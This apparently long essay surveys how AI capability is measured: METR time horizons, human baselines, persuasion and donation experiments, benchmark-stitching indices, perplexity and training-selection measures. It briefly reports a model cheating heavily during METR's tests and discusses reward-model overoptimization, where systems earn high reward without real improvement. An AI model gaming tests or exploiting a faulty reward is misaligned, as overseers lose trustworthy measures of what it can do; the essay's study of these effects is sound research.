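Comparing an AI system with people requires testing both on the same tasks, and the result depends heavily on which people are tested. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, had outside contractors make repairs to its software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff, who already knew the code. If a repair takes a staff member half an hour and a contractor five hours, an AI agent that needs two hours is faster than the contractor but slower than the staff member.

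A group can also outperform a system that is better than each of its members. If ten experts work independently on a problem and each has a 20 per cent chance of solving it within a day, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will. A system with a 60 per cent chance is three times as likely to succeed as any one expert, but less likely than the group. Some definitions of superintelligence compare the system with a large organisation, which is a much higher standard than the best individual.

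People also use tools, which now include AI. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If a system is compared with programmers who have the best available tools, the standard therefore rises as models improve. Comparing it with programmers who work without AI gives a more stable but less realistic standard.

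### How the budget changes the winner

In METR's RE-Bench, a test from 2024, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. The test consisted of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored higher than the experts. With thirty-two hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored higher. The agents found improvements quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

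Those agents are long out of date, but METR found a similar pattern in a newer test that measures the budget in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR estimated it using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further one per cent reduction took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

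Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, whereas $10,000 spent on people would improve it by about 4 per cent. The estimated expenditure horizons ran from $0 to $3,300, so even the best of these models was better value than people only for small jobs. METR considers the figure for human costs very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

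### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes people to complete.

The researchers first pay professionals to do each task as fast as they can. They typically collect about four attempts and take the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Times of one hour and four hours, for instance, give two hours. They then run the model six times on each task and fit a curve:

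ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Requiring 80 per cent success instead would cut it to about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth the length of their 50 per cent horizons.

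The horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. The unit is therefore the work of one person, and a long horizon doesn't show that a model can match a team.

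The estimates have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

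The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours on that set was unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which were at least eight hours long, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent in the same update. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised set of tasks and random variation between runs, and partly to new testing software.

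Measured time horizons also depend on how the results are analysed. METR (2026) lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent after correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model they had run in the same set-up.

### What critics say about the time horizon

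Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they question what that growth means, because human time is easy to understand but measures difficulty unevenly.

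In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50 per cent is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. METR answers that 80 per cent horizons show a very similar trend, and that measuring 99 per cent horizons would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50 per cent bar also seems less lenient given that the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts in the two sets that contain the longer tasks. Marcus is still right that the headline figure overstates how far anyone can rely on a model. If the fivefold ratio still holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about eight hours. METR accepts the complaint about software and expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

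Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Computers score the tasks automatically, nobody has to deal with other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR had listed these limitations itself. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that a long time horizon is poor evidence that a model could replace someone who knows the job.

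Recent tests of less tidy work support the critics on this point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80 per cent horizon for real work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

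### Persuasion, and what "significantly" means

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI and several groups of people change someone's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives each human group's effect compared with the control group, and AI's lead over that group, both in points on the 100-point scale.

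| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI to practise against | 9.7 | 4.1 |

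AI's lead over the public was twice its lead over the coached debaters. The tournament's amateurs did about as well as professional canvassers who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations, so the professionals were not the hardest group to beat.

Whether AI was "significantly" better depends on what the word means. In statistics, a difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and all five of AI's leads easily pass that test. But AI's effect was only about one and a half times that of the debaters before coaching. AI compares better by rank, since none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than AI's average.

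Even so, AI was far from winning every contest. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, AI persuaded 48 per cent, and the human groups persuaded between 24 and 34 per cent. Suppose AI and a member of the best human group each talk to a different opponent of the proposal. If the results are independent, only AI succeeds about 32 per cent of the time, and only the person succeeds about 18 per cent of the time. Otherwise both succeed or both fail, which counts as a draw. By contrast, a sprinter who always wins by a hundredth of a second wins every race, although the ratio between the runners' times is close to one.

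Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The gap had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, though it was still statistically significant, while the ratio of the AI effect to the human effect had risen from less than 2 to almost 5. The higher ratio means little because the remaining human effect could easily be zero.

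Whether the terms were equal is also debatable. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A campaign deciding whether to use AI or hire debaters should look at the full-speed result, because it would also get the AI's speed. The slowed-down version is a better test of which of them makes better use of a short message.

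### Filling in the blanks for donations

The last experiment measured money. Participants had a text conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The five blanks in "better than humans at pursuing goals" can be filled in as follows:

- Goal: get the participant to give as much of the £1 as possible straight after the conversation.
- Default: what people gave after chatting with an AI about a non-political topic.
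- Resources: a text conversation of up to ten turns, typically lasting ten minutes. AI could reply at full speed, and people had to type every message, with pasting disabled. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes for the best.
- Humans: 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.
- Unit: pence given per participant, on average.

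The AI system was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. It raised 21.3 pence more than the default, while the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. The AI's gain was therefore more than three times the canvassers' gain, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

AI's lead is more dependable than the ratio. The interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the lead stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be almost 11 at the bottom of that range and about 2.3 at the top. The ratio also counts only the money above the default. If the control group had given 30 pence on average, the total donations would be 51.3 pence with AI and 36.6 pence with canvassers, so AI would have raised only 1.4 times as much. Three times is still a fair description for a charity that pays for each conversation, because it would care about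 the extra money.

With the blanks filled in, the claim is definite enough for another team to repeat the experiment and find it false. It doesn't by itself cover other goals. The participants were strangers to their partners and had at most £1 to give, so the result may not hold for large gifts, spoken appeals or requests from a friend. It also doesn't extend to the same people's later donations. About four and a half months afterwards, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the conversations with AI nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave, so a charity looking for lasting supporters would have had no reason to prefer either.

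## Putting many test scores on one scale

The donation experiment measured only one goal. Rating how well a system pursues goals in general means combining results from many tasks, and the simplest way is to give each system a single score. This works fairly well for people, because those who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on mental arithmetic and shape puzzles. A person's overall score therefore predicts a good deal about how they will do on a test they haven't taken.

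Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objects that the number is useful only because people's abilities rise and fall together. That correlation need not hold across AI systems, or between AI systems and people. AlphaGo Zero is superhuman at Go but can't do arithmetic, so an average of the two abilities would describe neither. Language models will attempt almost any task, so researchers can at least check whether their scores rise and fall together.

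### How to build the scale

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests, because a test that was hard for the older ones is usually too easy for the newer ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by using models that took several tests to link the tests together, a method known as benchmark stitching. They give each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope:

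expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The score follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. It is close to zero when the test is far too hard for the model, exactly 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, and close to 100 per cent when the test is far too easy. The slope determines how quickly the score rises between these extremes. A steep test separates models well within a narrow range of ability but soon becomes too easy as models improve, while a shallow one stays informative over a wider range.

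Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A scores 73 per cent on it and model B scores 88 per cent, so their abilities are 1 and 2. Both also take a harder test, on which A scores 12 per cent and B scores 50. B's result means the harder test has difficulty 2, and A's result then means it has slope 2. Model C has taken only the harder test and scored 73 per cent, which gives it an ability of 2.5. Its expected score on the easy test is

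1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)) = 0.92

or 92 per cent. Model D has taken only the easy test and scored 27 per cent, so its ability is −1. C and D have no test in common, but they are now on the same scale, and the equation predicts that D would get only about 0.2 per cent on the harder test.

Real scores don't fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues found the values that came closest overall to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 tests.

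The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a utility function. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66 per cent more able. Differences are easier to interpret. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But how differences compare depends on the choice of curve, because a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another while keeping the models in the same order.

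### Evidence for one main factor

The equation fits well for something so simple. On tests with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in models' results. Ho and colleagues had used the same scores to fit the curves, so this figure somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy. They also checked the scale against METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Ability on the scale accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual tests.

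The trend has also held up so far. When the paper came out, the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, equivalent to a time horizon that doubles roughly every four months. In November 2026, METR's figure for the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolation, though one of them, Samuel Albanie, also worked on the method.

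Another way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If every test measured something unrelated, no single sum would capture much. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 models and standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The next two, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent.

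Those models and tests are now old. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis with harder tests from 2023 onwards. The first component explained only about half the variation, but it was still much larger than any other and gave every test a positive weight. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but poor at understanding video and at the hardest maths. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming test than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involved images.

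The tests changed as well as the models, so the drop from 80 per cent to half doesn't show that models have become more specialised. Epoch also filled gaps in its table with estimates based on similar results, which may have made the scores look more correlated than they are. Other studies have found either one factor or three. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on evaluating AI, attributes these disagreements partly to the changing set of AI systems that researchers test.

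### Why the scores might rise together

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two models from 2023 take a programming test and a vision test. One scores 20 on programming and 40 on vision, and the other scores 40 and 20. Two models from 2026 take the same tests. One scores 60 on programming and 80 on vision, and the other scores 80 and 60. Across all four models the correlation is 0.6, so programming scores seem to predict vision scores fairly well. But within each year, the model with the higher programming score has the lower vision score. The overall correlation would correctly lead someone to expect a 2026 model to beat a 2023 one on both tests, but it would mislead them if they were choosing between the two 2026 models.

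Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of this effect. Across 15 tests, it found a median correlation of 0.79 between models' rankings on tests in the same category and 0.68 on tests in different categories. The difference is surprisingly small, but models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* adds that many of the estimates rest on few models and the choice of models affects the result.

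A deeper problem is that two different worlds, which Epoch AI's post on Claudiness calls "deep" and "contingent", would produce the same correlations. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for training in each. The post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. It also points to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, though that spending would also make sense in the deep world if the training carried over to other tasks.

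The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. In the deep world, a high index is good evidence that a model will do well on them, while in the contingent world it is mainly evidence that the developer worked on tasks like those in the index. The obvious way to tell the two worlds apart is to give models an unusual test and see whether their scores follow the index. Epoch's post points out that this is hard to do, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so can't tell which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

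Correlations among the chosen tests don't show what would happen if someone added a different kind. SOOHAK, a maths test described in The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, has 340 difficult problems and 99 that contain contradictions or lack a clear answer. On the second set, a model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved the largest share of the difficult problems, 30 per cent, but GLM-5 spotted the largest share of the flawed ones, just under 50 per cent. Larger models and longer reasoning improved solving much more reliably than spotting. An index with only the first set would have ranked Gemini 3 Pro highest and shown nothing about how well models spot flaws. These models are no longer the strongest, but the example shows that a ranking can depend on whether the testers thought to include a particular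 kind of problem.

The choice of tests also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a test into two similar halves makes it count roughly twice, although the questions are the same. The index depends on weights, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does, but its weights partly reflect which tests happen to exist. Most existing tests have answers that a computer can check, and the 38 in the Rosetta paper lean towards maths and reasoning.

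### People on the same scale

Garfinkel's objection is strongest when the comparison includes people. On a single scale, every test's curve rises with ability, so the test-taker with more ability should do better on every test, apart from small exceptions due to noise. But many people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles that have been hard for AI models and do no better than guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The best models have shown the opposite pattern, and no assignment of abilities and difficulties can produce both results.

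The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, in *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026), tried giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each test has its own weights for the four abilities, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The test-takers included AI models and nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The lab named the four abilities after the tests that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests).

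Using four abilities instead of one gave much better predictions of the scores that the lab had left out. By late August 2026, models had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge and were about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks, but experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. Averaging these into one index would have hidden the differences between them, which were the most useful part of the answer. Even the "scientific knowledge" result needs careful interpretation, because the tests depend more on recall across a whole field than on the ability to do science. People with doctorates in the relevant subject got only 43 per cent on one chemistry test.

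The four abilities are less certain than their names suggest, and the evidence that four is the right number is much weaker than the evidence that one is too few. Only 6 per cent of the cells in the table of test-takers and tests contained a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. To stabilise the results, the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each model in a series is likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently.

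The profile also changes quickly. The lab projected that models would reach the level of domain experts on abstract puzzles in spring 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels in a newer set of interactive puzzles. The median tester isn't an expert and the puzzles are different, so this doesn't refute the projection, but it suggests that a human lead on puzzles may not last. Astra's score also depended on the software around the model. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone putting Astra on a common scale has to decide which score to use.

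### The uneven profiles of 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories from the same report, including 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

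A single ability could produce an uneven profile like this. A student might get 79 per cent in arithmetic and 25 per cent in physics because physics is harder, and other students might show the same gap. On two tests with slope 1, a difference in difficulty of about 2.4 units would produce OpenAI's two figures. A single scale can't account for a change of order, where one system is ahead on monitoring and another is ahead on serving code. OpenAI's figures cover only its own agents, so we can't tell from them whether this happens. A change of order seems likely when agents are compared with people, since an engineer who specialises in serving models can presumably complete far more than a quarter of such tasks.

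The overall rate is still a poor guide to any particular job. An agent that succeeds at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of serving tasks would average 36 per cent if one task in five were monitoring, and 57 per cent if three in five were. The average could therefore rise a lot without the agent improving, just because people gave it more of the work it was good at. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

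Results on tests of research judgement depart more clearly from the general trend. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. An AI model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

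Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 per cent, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could have produced those scores.

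The equation behind the index could fit such results with a nearly flat curve, which predicts about 50 per cent for every model. TASTE would then have almost no influence on any model's ability score, and the index would keep rising regardless. A flat curve could mean that the test is too hard for today's models, in which case stronger ones should eventually do better. Or it could mean that judging proposals depends on something that the usual training doesn't improve. We can't yet tell which is true, because with 92 pairs each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

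The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. One reader of the *TASTE* forum post doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

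*IdeaTaste* (2026) examines a related ability on a much larger scale, comparing more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with the work that human researchers in the same fields went on to do. The agents were better at finding the topics a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it pursued. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the agents had not simply noticed good ideas that people had missed.

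Poor judgement also shows up in finished work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, a team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, then abandoned them because of poor or artificial data. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the same kind of agent does well on research tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and those are the tasks most likely to be included in an index.

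A single score predicts results best when the models differ widely in ability, have had broadly similar training, and face tests like those that produced the score. A year's progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured would take a model from 50 per cent to about 63 per cent on a test with slope 1, and three years' progress would take it to about 84 per cent. Differences that large usually outweigh a developer's specialities. At any one time, though, the leading models are close together. The top ten in the Rosetta paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, a difference of at most five percentage points on such a test, so a modest speciality in programming or vision could easily reverse their order. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths, which are better for choosing a model for either kind of work. Comparisons with people need at least that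 much detail, and a high index is weak evidence of ability at work that is as hard to check as choosing a research direction until someone has tested that ability directly.

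## Measuring the training process

An index of test scores measures a finished system, whereas training quality is a property of the procedure that produced it. A developer with an excellent procedure and a small budget may produce a weaker model than a rival who trains inefficiently on a vast scale. To judge the procedure, developers can measure the score that training reaches, the computing power and data used to reach it, and how far that performance carries over to cases outside the training data.

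### Loss and perplexity

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which the network reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Researchers call its average error the loss.

Suppose a text contains only two words, "tea" and "coffee", in random order, and 80 per cent of them are "tea". Before each word, a model assigns a probability to both. Its loss on that word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that appeared. A model that always gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22 nats on each "tea" and 1.61 on each "coffee", so its average loss is

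0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats

Perplexity, which here is 1.65, is e raised to the power of the loss. It is the number of equally likely words that would be just as hard to predict. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.99 does even worse, with a perplexity of 2.5, because its loss on each "coffee" is 4.61 nats.

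No model can average less than 0.50 on this text, because the order of the words is random. Real text has a floor too, but nobody knows where it is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that as models approach the floor, smaller drops in loss will accompany larger gains in ability.

A model could get a low loss on its training text just by memorising it, so developers also test it on text it has never seen. Pachocki's figures come from a sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss, also called log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

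Comparing models from different developers is harder, because models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is usually an average per token. If one model reads a word as a single token with a loss of 1.2 nats, a model that predicts the word equally well but reads it as two tokens has an average loss of 0.6. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes the perplexity of Anthropic's models look better than it is. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with OpenAI's tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports that the model scored 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested that companies could in future report bits per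 byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a model splits words.

### The cost of reaching a given result

A low loss may come from a clever method or from a lot of computation. Measures of algorithmic efficiency separate the two by fixing a result and measuring how much computation it takes to reach it. Genewein and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast that amount is falling. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, and studies of language tasks found similar rates. Ho and colleagues, who built the common scale for benchmarks, estimated about sixfold a year for modern models. Over five years, a threefold annual gain reduces the computation needed by a factor of 243, and a sixfold gain by a factor of nearly 7,800.

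The estimates hold different things fixed. The AlexNet figure fixes accuracy on one set of images. The sixfold figure fixes a model's overall ability on the benchmark scale, so it includes improvements made after pretraining, which an estimate that fixed the loss would leave out. It doesn't fix the training data, so better data counts as better software. Epoch AI describes the method as a statistical analysis that divides the growth in ability between extra computation and better software. The estimate depends on which models are included. If the first model to reach some level of ability was trained very inefficiently, the next efficient model to match it will make progress look faster than it was.

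Data efficiency can be defined in the same way, as the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. A developer can trade one kind of efficiency for the other. For example, training on the same text several times needs less text but more computation.

Genewein and colleagues multiply a threefold gain in algorithms by a 1.5-fold gain in hardware per dollar and a 2.5-fold rise in spending to get about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Raw computation is a poor guide to how good a model is because the same result takes less computation over time. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a result that once took 10²⁶ operations would take fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced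 the frontier.

### How hard training selects

Training makes some behaviours more likely and others less so, and the strength of this selection can be measured without asking what it was for. The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers to a question and a scoring program keeps the best. The KL divergence of the kept answers from the model's ordinary answers is

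KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of ordinary answers that would score at least as high as a given one. Ordinary answers are spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. The winner is at u when one of the n answers lands there and the other n − 1 score lower, so that position is n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely for a winner as for an ordinary answer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among winners, which is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln(1 − u). That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The formula assumes that no two answers tie.

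With 16 answers, the result is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Yudkowsky's score for the same winner is the average of −log₂ u, which comes to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) / ln 2 = 4.88 bits

Part of the gap arises because the improbability score averages more than zero even without selection. With only one answer to choose from, the KL divergence is zero, but the improbability score averages 1.44 bits. Subtracting this baseline from the score leaves 3.43 bits, which is still more than the KL divergence of 2.65 bits.

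The rest of the gap comes from luck. Choosing among 16 answers can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely, so the KL divergence can't exceed 4 bits. But if the chosen answer happens to be a one-in-a-thousand answer, its improbability score is about 10 bits. The KL divergence is therefore a better measure of how hard a process selected than the improbability score, which is better for measuring how unusual the result was.

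Neither number shows whether the selection did any good, because that depends on the scoring program. Developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when someone selects very hard on such a network's scores, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate its ratings. As they selected harder on a smaller model's scores, those scores kept rising, but the stand-in's ratings rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the ratings roughly followed

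gain = αd − βd²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β. That is twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the best results came from choosing among 16 answers, then choosing among about 4,200 would be no better than taking the first answer. Larger reward models, and more data to train them on, delayed the decline.

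Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. This moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so equal KL divergences don't mean that two methods have optimised equally hard. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, found that if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a system can earn an extremely high reward while staying very close to its starting point and doing nothing more useful than before. Keeping the KL divergence small therefore doesn't reliably protect against a faulty reward.

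### Bostrom's equation

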